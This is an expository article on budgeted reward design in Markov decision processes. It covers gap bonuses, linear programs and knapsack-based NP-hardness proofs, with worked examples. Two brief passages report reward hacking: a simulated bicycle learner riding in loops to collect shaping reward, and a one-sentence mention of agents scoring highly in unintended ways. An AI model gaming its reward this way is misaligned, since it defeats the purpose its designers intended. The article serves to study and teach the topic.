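# Steering a reinforcement-learning agent with a limited budget of reward bonuses

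## The problem: a designer, an agent and a fixed budget

Budgeted reward design is the problem of changing an agent's behaviour by adding a limited amount of reward to its environment. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). A second party, the designer, has a stake in the agent's behaviour but cannot give it orders. She can attach bonuses to particular choices, up to a fixed total, and must decide where to put them. The agent then does whatever maximizes its own reward plus the bonuses. Economists have studied the wider family of such problems, called principal-agent problems, since the 1970s. Computer scientists took up this version in 2008 and have called it policy teaching, reward design and principal-agent reward shaping, among other names.

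*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses a navigation app such as Waze as its example. Drivers want the fastest route. The company behind the app may also want some of them to take roads that few people use, or to drive near shops that have paid for advertising. It also relies on drivers to report incidents, which they can be reluctant to do. The company can't force drivers to do these things, but it can offer them points in a game or a limited supply of coupons.

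*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversarial case from network security, in which an attacker breaks into one computer after another on the way to a valuable target and a defender plants decoys along the way. A decoy acts as a bonus because it raises the reward the attacker expects at that point in the network, though the attacker never receives the added reward. The defender gains whenever the attacker ends up at a decoy. The mathematics is still close to that of the coupons, because the defender has few decoys and the attacker goes where the apparent reward is highest.

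Without a limit on the bonuses, the designer could induce any behaviour she liked by making them large enough. Yet research often leaves the limit out. In social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose when everyone does, researchers commonly alter the agents' rewards. According to *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such work typically ignores the size of these changes and offers no general procedure for finding the smallest one that works.

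### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent that makes decisions in sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for taking that action. For a driver, a state might be a junction at a given time of the evening, an action might be a turn, and the reward might be the minutes saved. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

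A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state or, in some formulations, a probability for each action. Its value V(π, r) is the total reward the agent can expect if it begins at the start state and follows π. There are two common ways to define this total. Ben-Porat and colleagues add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Wu and colleagues let the process continue indefinitely and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually just below 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

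The Q-function breaks a policy down into single choices. Q(s, a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s now and follows the policy afterwards:

```
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)
```

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′, V(s′) is the value of the policy from s′ onwards, and γ equals 1 if there is no discounting. A policy that picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state is optimal. The Q-function shows the designer how much the agent would lose by taking a single detour, and a bonus has to make up for that loss.

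Another description of behaviour, the occupancy measure, records how often the agent does each thing. For a given policy, m(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with an occasion t steps ahead counting as γ^t of an occasion. Multiply each m(s, a) by r(s, a), add up the products, and the result is the value of the policy. This is a considerable simplification. Changing one action in a policy can change the chance of reaching every later state, so value is a complicated function of the policy, but it is a plain weighted sum of the occupancies. In return the occupancies have to balance. In each state they must add up to the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow from the states that lead to it:

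```
Σ m(s, a) over actions a  =  ρ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · m(s′, a′)
```

where ρ(s) is the probability that the process starts in s. Any set of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, which lets Wu and colleagues replace the search over policies by a search over such numbers. Two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same occupancy measure.

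### The optimisation problem

The designer and the agent play a Stackelberg game, which is a game in which one side commits itself first and the other side sees the commitment before it moves. The designer announces a bonus scheme b, a non-negative extra reward b(s, a) for each state and action. The agent then chooses a best response, meaning a policy that maximises its own reward plus the bonuses. Write r for the agent's own reward, g for the designer's reward and B for her budget. Her problem is then:

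```
maximise    V(π, g)    over bonus schemes b and policies π
subject to  Σ b(s, a) ≤ B, summed over all states and actions
            b(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a
            π maximises the agent's value V(·, r + b)
```

The last constraint makes the problem difficult because it contains the agent's own optimisation problem, whose solution depends on the bonuses the designer is still choosing. If b were fixed, it would be routine to find the agent's optimal policies and pick the best of them for the designer. Choosing b and π together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

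The designer's reward g does not include the bonuses, so she loses nothing by spending up to B, but she cannot spend more. Bonuses cannot be negative, so she can make other actions more attractive but cannot penalise the agent's favourite action.

The budget in this formulation is a total-bonus budget, which caps everything the designer offers, whether or not the agent collects it. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) instead uses an expected-payment budget, which caps V(π, b), the bonuses the agent can expect to collect under the policy it actually follows. It also sets a separate limit on the bonus in any one state. The two budgets can measure the same bonus very differently. Suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of visiting a state, and visits it at most once. A bonus of 1 there uses 1 of a total-bonus budget but, ignoring time discounting,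 only 0.1 of an expected-payment budget. If the agent instead visits the state five times and collects the bonus each time, the bonus still uses 1 of the total-bonus budget but 5 of the expected-payment budget. A total-bonus budget suits a defender with a fixed number of decoys, while a firm that pays out discounts is more likely to care about the expected payment.

Formulations also differ in where the designer can place a bonus. Ben-Porat and colleagues allow one on every pair of state and action. Zhang and Parkes put bonuses on states, so the agent receives the same extra reward whatever it does there. Wu and colleagues also put bonuses on states, but only on a list of candidate states where a decoy could stand. In most of their analysis, the designer earns 1 (discounted over time) for each visit to a candidate state and nothing elsewhere.

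This setup assumes that the designer knows the agent's reward function and how the environment responds to the agent's actions. It also assumes that the agent has finished learning, can work out an optimal policy and takes each bonus at face value. Zhang and Parkes add that the agent is "myopically rational", meaning that it responds to the present offer and does not behave badly now in the hope of a better offer later. These assumptions remove much of the difficulty that economists study in principal-agent problems, where the agent often has private information or takes actions the principal cannot observe.

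When several policies are equally good for the agent, the basic model assumes that it follows the one the designer likes best. This assumption enters through the maximisation above, which runs over π as well as b. The payoff the designer calculates is therefore optimistic, and Ben-Porat and colleagues say plainly that the assumption makes the model less general. It is still convenient, because the smallest bonuses that change an agent's behaviour usually leave it exactly indifferent.

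### An example with four paths

In a small example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent makes two moves. From the start state s0, it goes left to s1 or right to s2. From s1 it can go left to s3 or right to s4, and from s2 it can go left to s4 or right to s5. The process ends at s3, s4 or s5. Moves are deterministic and rewards are not discounted, so a policy amounts to a path. Going left from s0 gives the agent a reward of 5 and the designer 2, while going right gives the agent 4 and the designer 3. The move from s1 to s3 gives the agent 2 and the designer 1.5, the move from s2 to s5 gives each of them 2, and either move into s4 gives the agent 3 and the designer nothing. Adding the rewards from the two moves on each path gives the following totals.

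| Path | Agent's own reward | Designer's reward | Agent's loss against its best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, s1, s4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| s0, s1, s3 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| s0, s2, s4 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| s0, s2, s5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

With no bonus, the agent follows its default policy, the path through s1 to s4, which gives the designer 2. She would most like the agent to reach s5, where she would get 5, but suppose her budget is 1. The path to s5 gives the agent 6, and bonuses can raise that to at most 7. The default path still gives the agent at least 8, since no bonus can lower it, so she cannot get the agent to take the path to s5.

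Two other paths are worth exactly 1 less to the agent than the default, and the designer's budget is enough to close either gap. The path to s3 is worth 3.5 to her and the path through s2 to s4 only 3, so she aims for s3 and places her whole budget on the move left from s1. This raises the agent's Q-value for going left at s1 from 2 to 3, equal to its Q-value for going right. The Q-values at s0 are still 8 for left and 7 for right, so the agent still goes left there. The agent is now indifferent between s3 and s4 and breaks the tie in the designer's favour, which raises her reward from 2 to 3.5. The published text puts this bonus on a move left from s3, but the agent makes no move from s3 because it is a terminal state, so the bonus belongs on the action that leads there.

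The example also shows that the designer's payoff can change abruptly. With a budget of 0.99 she cannot move the agent to another path, so she gets 2, the same as with no budget. At 1 her payoff jumps to 3.5, where it stays until the budget reaches 2 and she can move the agent to the path to s5. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that two bonus schemes can be arbitrarily close and still give the designer very different payoffs. Conventional methods for bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another, are of little help here because a designer who adjusted her bonuses in small steps would see no improvement until she crossed a threshold.

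### Shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged

In reinforcement learning, "reward shaping" more often means something with nearly the opposite purpose. When the reward for a task comes late or seldom, a programmer adds smaller rewards along the way to guide the agent. She wants the agent to learn faster while the optimal policy stays the same, but the added rewards can change that policy. In a well-known case, a simulated learner on a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on each lap.

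Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a higher number the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, add the difference

```
F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

to its reward. Over a whole run the differences cancel. The potential of each state along the way enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two terms equal in size. Only −Φ(s0) is left over, the same amount for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Riding in circles no longer pays, because the agent gives back on the way out what it gained on the way in.

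Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive factor, adding potential differences is the only modification that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Without more knowledge of the MDP, any other modification could make a suboptimal policy look optimal. They traced several known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential differences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

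A designer with a budget needs a bonus scheme outside that set, because she wants to change the agent's optimal policies. A programmer who wants faster learning would consider such a change a bug. In a process that stops after a fixed number of steps, without discounting, the differences in potential add up to the potential of the final state minus that of the start state. They leave the ranking of paths unchanged only if all final states have the same potential. The designer's bonus in the four-path example doesn't meet this condition, because a bonus of 1 for moving from s1 to s3, with none for moving from s1 to s4, would require the potential of s3 to exceed that of s4 by 1.

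### Origins

Zhang and Parkes began with everyday cases: a teacher who gives gold stars for correct answers, parents who allow more television if their child comes home straight after school, and a firm that offers discounts. They named the task value-based policy teaching. "Value-based" distinguishes it from the simpler task of inducing one policy chosen in advance. A teacher may approve of many study methods but not know which is the best one she can bring about with a limited number of gold stars, so she has to choose the target method and the incentives together. They also considered a designer who does not know the agent's rewards and has to infer them from how the agent reacts to successive offers.

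They knew of no earlier work on the problem. The closest work they found in computer science was by Monderer and Tennenholtz, who in 2003 studied "k-implementation", in which an outside party promises payments to the players of a game to influence what they do. Those games have a single round, and the outside party can promise unlimited sums. Such promises can influence the players even when some of the money is never paid, which is another reason to distinguish bonuses offered from bonuses paid.

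*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) places policy teaching within a broader framework called environment design. Environment design takes the agent as given, perhaps because it is a human being or a robot with fixed hardware, and looks for limited changes to its surroundings that will lead it to decide differently. Much of artificial intelligence does the reverse, designing an agent for a given environment. Besides offering payments, a designer can rearrange a website's pages to make uploading easier, alter the bandwidth of a network link or put an obstacle in a robot's way. The framework also treats ties differently from the basic model. In its formulation for a known agent, the designer assumes that an agent indifferent between several options will pick the one that suits her least, and she chooses the best change on that assumption.

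The 2024 papers returned to bonuses in Markov decision processes, with a cap on the total offered. Ben-Porat and colleagues looked for classes of problems in which an efficient algorithm can come provably close to the best bonus scheme. Wu and colleagues asked how well a scheme works when the agent breaks ties unfavourably, perceives the bonuses inaccurately or fails to find its best response. They had in mind both network defence and the training of autonomous agents. A carelessly designed reward function can let such an agent score highly in ways its designers did not intend, a failure known as reward hacking.

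## What it costs to induce one given policy

Once the designer has chosen a target policy for the agent to follow, she has to find the smallest bonuses that make it optimal for the agent. This is much easier than the full problem because she no longer has to compare target policies. In many cases she can use the agent's own values to calculate each bonus separately, and in the rest she can solve a linear program.

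### Paying the gap

Let V*(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onwards when there are no bonuses, and let Q* be the Q-function of its default policy. The gap of an action is the difference between them:

```
gap(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)
```

The gap is zero for the agent's default action and never negative for any other. It is the negative of the advantage function in reinforcement learning. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' method, the designer gives the target action in each state a bonus equal to its gap and gives the other actions no bonus.

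In the four-path example, suppose she wants the agent to reach s5 by going right at s0 and s2. At s2 the agent gets 3 by going left and 2 by going right, so the gap is 1. At s0 the agent's best total is 8. If it goes right there, it gets 4 for that move and, by default, 3 at s2, for a total of 7, so this gap is also 1. The two bonuses add up to 2, which is the agent's loss on this path.

It isn't obvious that gaps calculated without bonuses will still be right once the bonuses are in place. A bonus at s2 might make s2 more attractive and so change the amount needed at s0. To rule this out, take the Bellman optimality equation, which determines the agent's best achievable value in every state. With a bonus scheme b it reads:

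```
V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + b(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]
```

V* solves this equation. For the target action, the expression in brackets is Q* plus the gap, and that sum is V*(s) by the definition of the gap. For any other action it is Q*(s, a), which cannot exceed V*(s). The maximum is therefore V*(s), and the target action attains it. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so V* is still the best value the agent can achieve, and following the target policy achieves it. With a fixed horizon and no discounting, the same conclusion follows by working backwards from the last step.

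The proof also shows that with these bonuses the agent's expected return in every state remains V*(s), because each bonus only makes up for what the agent loses by leaving its default policy. Ben-Porat and colleagues base their algorithm for trees on this fact. It lets the designer calculate the bonus needed for an action in one state without knowing which bonuses she will offer in later states.

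They claim that the agent's value stays the same in every state under any minimal bonus scheme, which is slightly too strong. In the four-path example, the designer could offer a single bonus of 2 for the move from s2 to s5 instead of two bonuses of 1. The total bonus is the same and the agent's value at the start is still 8, but its value at s2 rises from 3 to 4.

### Adding up the gaps along a path

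When moves are deterministic and rewards undiscounted, the total has a simple form. Suppose the target policy takes the agent through the states s0, s1, …, sH, where sH is terminal, and write a_t for the action it takes at step t. The gap at that step is:

```
gap(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_t) − r(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_{t+1})
```

Summing these along the path cancels every V* between the first and the last, as happens to the potentials in the reward shaping of Ng and colleagues. V* is zero at the terminal state, so the total is V*(s0) minus the rewards along the path, which is the agent's default value minus the value of the target path.

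The bonuses along the target path must total at least the difference between V*(s0), the value of the agent's default policy, and the path's value without bonuses. No bonus is negative, so the agent can always get at least V*(s0) by keeping to its default, and the bonuses must make the target path at least as good. A budget of B is therefore enough to induce a path if and only if the path is worth at most B less to the agent than its default. The designer can calculate the required total from these two values, and needs the individual gaps only when she places the bonuses.

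She can ignore states that the agent never reaches under the target policy. A complete policy that leads to s5 also specifies a move at s1, and if that move were to go left, the gap formula would add another bonus of 1 there. That bonus would have no effect, because the agent never visits s1 on its way to s5. For deterministic problems, Ben-Porat and colleagues place bonuses only along the agent's path.

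The calculation assumes that the agent visits each state at most once. If a path has loops, Ben-Porat and colleagues make a separate copy of every state for each step up to the horizon H, which gives |S| · H states and no loops. The designer can then offer a different bonus each time the agent returns to a state.

### Bonuses offered and bonuses collected

If chance plays a part in where the agent goes, the two kinds of budget give different prices. Under an expected-payment budget, the price is still the agent's loss. With the gap bonuses in place the agent expects V*(s0) in all, and V(π, r) of this comes from its own rewards, so the bonuses must supply the rest:

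```
V(π, b) = V*(s0) − V(π, r)
```

As on the deterministic path, the designer cannot pay less, because the agent would then do better by keeping to its default. This holds in every Markov decision process, including those with loops and those with states the agent can reach in several ways. So a designer who can reward individual actions and cares only about expected payment cannot do better than paying the gaps.

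Under a total-bonus budget, by contrast, each gap counts in full. Suppose the target action has a gap of 5 in each of a hundred states, and the agent always reaches exactly one of them, each with probability 0.01. Ignoring discounting, each bonus uses 5 of a total-bonus budget but only 0.05 of an expected-payment budget, so the designer has to offer 500 to pay out 5. A target policy that prescribes unusual behaviour in many rare situations can therefore fit within an expected-payment budget but exceed a total-bonus budget of the same size.

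Loops have the opposite effect, because the agent collects the bonus again each time it returns to a state. *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can move back and forth between two states, x and y, and earns 1 for every move. The target policy earns nothing and tells the agent to stay in x forever if it starts there, and to leave for good if it starts in y. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's default value is 10 in either state. Staying in x for one step and then returning to the default is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the gap in x is 1. Leaving from y is worth nothing, so the gap there is 10. An agent that starts in x collects a bonus of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10.

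In *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, Dufton and Larson (2009) extended policy teaching to several agents and, like Zhang and Parkes, limited the expected payment. In their main results, Gan and colleagues instead use the square root of the sum of the squared changes in reward, so one large bonus uses more of the budget than several small ones with the same total.

Ben-Porat and colleagues cap the total bonus offered, but say that their methods also work for a limit on the bonuses the agent collects. They acknowledge that the agent may never collect everything on offer, and compare this with "money burning" in the economic literature. They also consider a designer for whom a unit of bonus costs more in some places than in others. For instance, an employer may find it more expensive to get an employee to take on a challenging project than to finish a routine task.

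### When one bonus serves several states

Closing each gap with a separate bonus can use more of a total-bonus budget than necessary. For example, suppose an agent starts in state u or v with equal probability. In either state it can decline, which ends the process with a reward of 0, or accept, which gives a reward of −1 and leads to a third state, z. The only action in z gives a reward of 0 and ends the process. The agent declines by default, but the designer wants it to accept in both states.

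Accepting has a gap of 1 in each of u and v, so a designer who follows the gap formula offers 2 in total. She could instead put a single bonus of 1 on the action in z. Accepting in either state would then earn the agent −1 + 1 = 0, the same as declining, so the target policy would be optimal. A smaller total would not be enough, because accepting in u is optimal only if the agent collects at least 1 in bonuses in u or z.

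Placing the bonus in z lowers the total because u and v both lead there. With a hundred such starting states, the gap formula would require a total of 100, while a bonus of 1 in z would still be enough. The expected bonus collected is the same under both schemes, because the agent collects exactly one bonus of 1 in each.

It is possible to say exactly where the saving comes from. Take any bonus scheme under which the target policy π is optimal, and let e(s) be the amount by which the agent's value in state s now exceeds V*(s). This amount cannot be negative in any state the agent reaches. Comparing the agent's values with and without bonuses gives the bonus on each target action:

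```
b(s, π(s)) = gap(s, π(s)) + e(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · e(s′)
```

To raise the agent's value in a state s′ by 1, the designer has to offer 1 more there. She can then lower the bonus in each state that leads to s′ by γ times the probability of the move. On a tree, only one state leads to s′, so she removes at most what she adds, and the gap formula gives a minimal scheme. If the move to s′ succeeds only half the time, delaying the bonus until the agent arrives doubles the amount needed. The formula also gives a minimal scheme along a deterministic path that visits no state twice, even in a graph where many paths cross, because the agent enters each state from only one other. In the example, two states lead to z with certainty, so adding 1 to the bonus at z lets the designer remove a total of 2 from the bonuses in those states.

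In a proof about trees, Ben-Porat and colleagues state that the gap formula is minimal for any policy the budget can induce. The example shows that this general claim is false, but they rely on it only for trees and deterministic problems, where it holds.

The scheme that offers the smallest total does not always have the smallest expected payment. Add a third starting state, w, as likely as u and v, from which the agent always goes to z. With separate bonuses in u and v, the designer offers 2 in total, but the agent collects a bonus of 1 only two times out of three, so the expected payment is 2/3. With a single bonus in z, she offers only 1, but the agent collects it every time, so the expected payment is 1. The single bonus also leaves the agent 1/3 better off on average than it was without bonuses, because it collects the bonus when it starts in w, where it would have gone to z anyway.

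Gan and colleagues use a similar arrangement to prove a result about fairness among agents. Many copies of a state lead to one common state, where a single bonus of 1 is enough to correct an agent's behaviour. Changing the rewards elsewhere would take a far larger budget, since the designer would have to repeat the change in every copy.

### Linear programs for the general case

In a general graph, the designer has to find the best combination of local and shared bonuses. She can do this with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Standard software solves large linear programs quickly. For a fixed target policy π and a total-bonus budget, the program is:

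```
minimise    Σ b(s, a) over all states and actions
subject to  V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + b(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)
                for every state s
            V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + b(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)
                for every state s and every other action a
            b(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a
```

The unknowns are the bonuses b and the agent's values V. The first constraint sets V to the value of the target policy with the bonuses included, and the second ensures that no other action is better. The program is linear because the target policy is fixed, so the transition probabilities that multiply V are known numbers. If the designer were also choosing the policy, those probabilities would vary with her choice and the constraints would no longer be linear. She can relax the first constraint to an inequality like the second for any state that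 the agent never reaches under the target policy, to avoid using bonuses on behaviour she will never see.

In the example with u, v and z, the program sets the bonus in z to 1 and all others to 0. If the total exceeds her budget, she cannot induce the target policy.

Gan and colleagues use essentially these constraints, with a small margin ε added to the second so that the agent strictly prefers the target. Their cost measure involves squares, which makes the problem convex rather than linear, but still tractable. They point out that it becomes a linear program if the cost is the cumulative payment. With the target fixed, the occupancy measure m(s, π(s)) is known in advance, so the designer only has to multiply each bonus by it in the objective.

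Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, also give a linear program for inducing a policy specified in advance when the designer knows the agent's rewards. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, had set out such a program a year earlier. It minimises the discounted bonuses that the agent can expect to collect from the start state. Both the agent's own reward R and the bonus b depend only on the state, so the designer has one number to choose per state. For every action a that is not the target action, she has to satisfy:

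```
(Pπ − Pa) · (I − γ · Pπ)⁻¹ · (R + b) ≥ ε
```

Pπ is the table of transition probabilities under the target policy, Pa is the corresponding table for an agent that takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. R + b is the agent's reward in each state, including the bonus. Multiplying by the inverse matrix converts these rewards into long-run values under the target policy. Multiplying by the first factor then gives the value of the states that the target action leads to minus the value of those that a leads to, and this difference must be at least ε. Zhang and Parkes took this condition, without the ε, from Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

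Dufton and Larson adapted the program to a designer who has to offer every agent the same bonuses. Their example is a website whose owner wants all visitors to view certain pages in a particular order, though the visitors have different interests. Each agent adds its own constraints, but for a given state and action these differ only in a constant, because the agents face the same transitions and discount the future equally. The designer can therefore keep only the most demanding constraint for each state and action, so the program for a thousand agents is no larger than the program for one. The program may have no solution, in which case no single scheme within the designer's limits can teach the policy to all the agents.

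If the agents discount the future differently, a common scheme may not exist, even when the designer has an unlimited budget and can reward individual actions. Gan and colleagues show this with the states x and y described above and two agents that have the same rewards. The patient agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and the impatient one 0.5. Let β be the bonus for staying in x and δ the bonus for leaving y. The patient agent, when in y, could move to x and collect β forever, so δ must be at least 1 + 9β to make it leave. But the impatient agent, when in x, can go to y and collect the leaving bonus, so it stays only if δ is at most 4β − 2. No non-negative β and δ satisfy both conditions. Gan and colleagues prove that when all the agents have the same discount factor, a common scheme of bonuses on actions always exists, though it may be expensive.

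### Bonuses on states alone

A designer who can reward actions can induce any policy if her budget is large enough, because she can give each action in the policy a bonus that makes the agent prefer it. She cannot induce every policy if she can only reward states, because the agent gets a state's bonus whatever it does there. She can then influence its choice only through bonuses on the states that come next.

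Suppose a student can choose whether to study for a test. Studying reduces the student's reward by 1 and raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9. A teacher who can reward studying itself needs to offer only 1, the gap. If she can reward only a correct answer, the extra 0.4 of probability has to make up for the lost reward, so the bonus must be 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. Her expected payment is then 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the gap formula no longer gives the right amount. The student is also no longer indifferent to the scheme, ending up 1.25 better off than with no bonus, because not studying would still have given an even chance of earning it.

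As the two probabilities get closer, the bonus needed grows without limit. If studying makes no difference to the chance of a correct answer, no bonus on the answer can make the student study. In general, bonuses on states cannot change an agent's preference between two actions that have the same transition probabilities in a given state. The programs of Zhang and Parkes and of Dufton and Larson have no solution in this case, because the row of Pπ − Pa for that state is all zeros and the condition requires zero to be at least ε.

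Bonuses on states can fail even when the actions lead to different states. Zhang and Parkes give the example of two states in each of which the agent can stay or move to the other. Suppose the designer wants it to stay wherever it is. The agent strictly prefers staying in a state only if that state is worth more than the other, which can't be true of both. At best, she can make the two states equally valuable, which leaves the agent indifferent. If she can put bonuses on actions, she can reward it for staying.

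Whether this restriction matters in practice depends partly on how the designer defines the states. Drivers arrive at the same next junction whether or not they report an incident, so a bonus for reaching the junction doesn't encourage reports. If the navigation company records whether the driver has reported, it can treat "at the junction, having reported" as a separate state and attach the bonus to that. Splitting states this way lets a designer turn any bonus on an action into a bonus on a state, provided she can observe which action the agent took.

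## Why choosing the target behaviour is NP-hard

A designer can quickly calculate the bonuses needed to induce a given target policy, but there are usually far too many policies to check them all. An agent with two actions in each of 50 states has 2^50 deterministic policies, about a million billion. The agent can still find its own best policy easily among these by working through the states one at a time. The designer can't do that, because a bonus she offers in one state leaves less of the budget for the others.

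A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### The reduction from knapsack

The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is by a reduction, which rewrites every instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. Ben-Porat and colleagues start from the knapsack problem. Given n items, where item i has weight c_i and value v_i, the task is to maximize the total value of the chosen items while keeping their total weight at most C.

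To turn this into a design problem, let the agent move from the start state to one of n sites, each with probability 1/n. At site i it can refuse, which gives both parties 0, or comply, which costs the agent c_i and earns the designer v_i. The process then ends. The designer's total bonus budget B equals the capacity C.

With no bonuses the agent refuses everywhere. The gap of complying at site i is c_i, so the agent complies there if and only if the bonus b_i for complying is at least c_i. A bonus for refusing would only make matters worse, and a bonus on the random first move would have no effect. The designer's expected payoff is therefore:

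```
(1/n) · Σ v_i, summed over the sites where b_i ≥ c_i
```

The proof has two directions. For the first, suppose a set of items fits in the knapsack and has total value v. The designer offers a bonus of exactly c_i at the site for each item i in the set, and nothing elsewhere. Her bonuses add up to the total weight of the items, which is at most C and so within her budget. Her expected payoff is v/n.

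Conversely, any bonus scheme within the budget that earns the designer v/n gives a way to pack the knapsack, which is to take the items whose sites have a bonus of at least c_i. Each item weighs no more than the bonus at its site, so the packed items weigh at most B = C in total, and their total value is v. The best bonus scheme therefore gives the best packing, and a fast algorithm for finding that scheme would solve every knapsack problem fast. Elsewhere Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The costs here fall outside that range, but adding a constant to the agent's reward for both actions at every site, then rescaling the rewards and the budget, brings the rewards within it.

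### Three sites and a budget of 9

Suppose there are three sites and the designer has a budget of 9.

| Site | Agent's cost of complying | Designer's gain | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 38 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 45 | 9 |

She does better by funding sites 2 and 3 than by buying sites in order of gain per unit of cost. Sites 2 and 3 use her whole budget of 9, and their gains add up to 83. If she bought in order of the ratio, she would fund site 1, which has the best ratio, and then site 2. Those two cost 7 and their gains add up to 68, and the remaining 2 is too little for site 3. The agent lands on each site with probability 1/3, so the expected payoff is 83/3, or about 27.7, with sites 2 and 3, and 68/3, or about 22.7, with sites 1 and 2.

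As in the four-path example, a bonus just below the agent's cost buys nothing. If the designer offered 2.9, 3.9 and 2.2 at the three sites, she would commit her whole budget and the agent would still refuse everywhere. Her best total therefore rises in steps:

| Budget | Sites to fund | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|
| below 3 | none | 0 |
| 3 to just under 4 | 1 | 30 |
| 4 to just under 5 | 2 | 38 |
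| 5 to just under 7 | 3 | 45 |
| 7 to just under 8 | 1 and 2 | 68 |
| 8 to just under 9 | 1 and 3 | 75 |
| 9 to just under 12 | 2 and 3 | 83 |
| 12 or more | all | 113 |

As the budget grows from 3 to 5, the best plan switches from site 1 to site 2 to site 3, dropping the previous site each time. The designer therefore can't solve the problem for a small budget and then add to that solution as the budget increases.

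### The earlier proof, and the part played by the cap

Zhang and Parkes proved their own version of the problem NP-hard in 2008, also by a reduction from knapsack. Their agent considers the n items in a fixed order and takes or leaves each one, rather than landing on one site at random. They attach bonuses to states, so each item needs two states, one for having taken it and one for having left it. Adding a start and an end state gives 2n + 2 states. Taking item i lowers the agent's reward by c_i · γ^(−i) and raises the designer's by v_i · γ^(−i). The factor γ^(−i) cancels the discounting, so late items count as much as early ones.

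Every move in this chain is deterministic, so the agent collects each bonus on its path with certainty. The discounted payments for the items it takes add up to their total weight, so a cap of C on the expected payment acts as the knapsack's capacity. The problem is therefore NP-hard under an expected-payment budget too, even without randomness.

Zhang and Parkes note that the problem stays hard if the designer subtracts her payments from her gain. They raise her gain from item i to (v_i + c_i) · γ^(−i), which leaves her with v_i · γ^(−i) after she pays for it, and the cap again gives a knapsack problem. They leave open the complexity of the problem when she subtracts her payments but has no cap.

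With bonuses on actions, that last case turns out to be easy. The cheapest expected payment for a policy π is the agent's loss, V*(s0) − V(π, r), so the designer's net payoff is:

```
V(π, g) − [V*(s0) − V(π, r)]  =  V(π, g + r) − V*(s0)
```

V*(s0) is the same for every policy, so the designer only has to find the policy that maximises the two parties' combined reward, which means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. This derivation doesn't settle the version that Zhang and Parkes left open, because they put bonuses on states, where the smallest bonus that induces a policy can exceed the agent's loss from following it.

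Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) report a similar contrast in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*. Their designer has no cap and wants to bring the agent to a set of target states with the highest possible probability, at the lowest expected cost. If she knows the agent's rewards, she can compute the best incentives in polynomial time. The three-site problem is hard because the cap forces the designer to give up one worthwhile site to have enough budget for another.

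### Deterministic paths

Ben-Porat and colleagues give a second proof for problems without chance, based on the weight-constrained shortest path problem. Each edge of a graph has a cost and a weight, and the task is to find a path between two points that minimises total cost while keeping total weight at most W. For example, if a road's weight is the number of minutes a driver spends on it and its cost is the noise the driver causes there, the task is to find the quietest route that takes at most W minutes.

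In the corresponding design problem, the agent's reward for a road is minus the minutes and the designer's reward is minus the noise. By default, the agent takes the fastest route. Let W0 be its length in minutes, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. On a deterministic path the bonuses only have to cover the agent's loss, so with a budget of B the designer can induce exactly the routes that take at most W0 + B minutes. With B = W − W0, these are the routes that take at most W minutes. The best one for the designer is the quietest, which solves the original problem. If W is less than W0, no route meets the limit.

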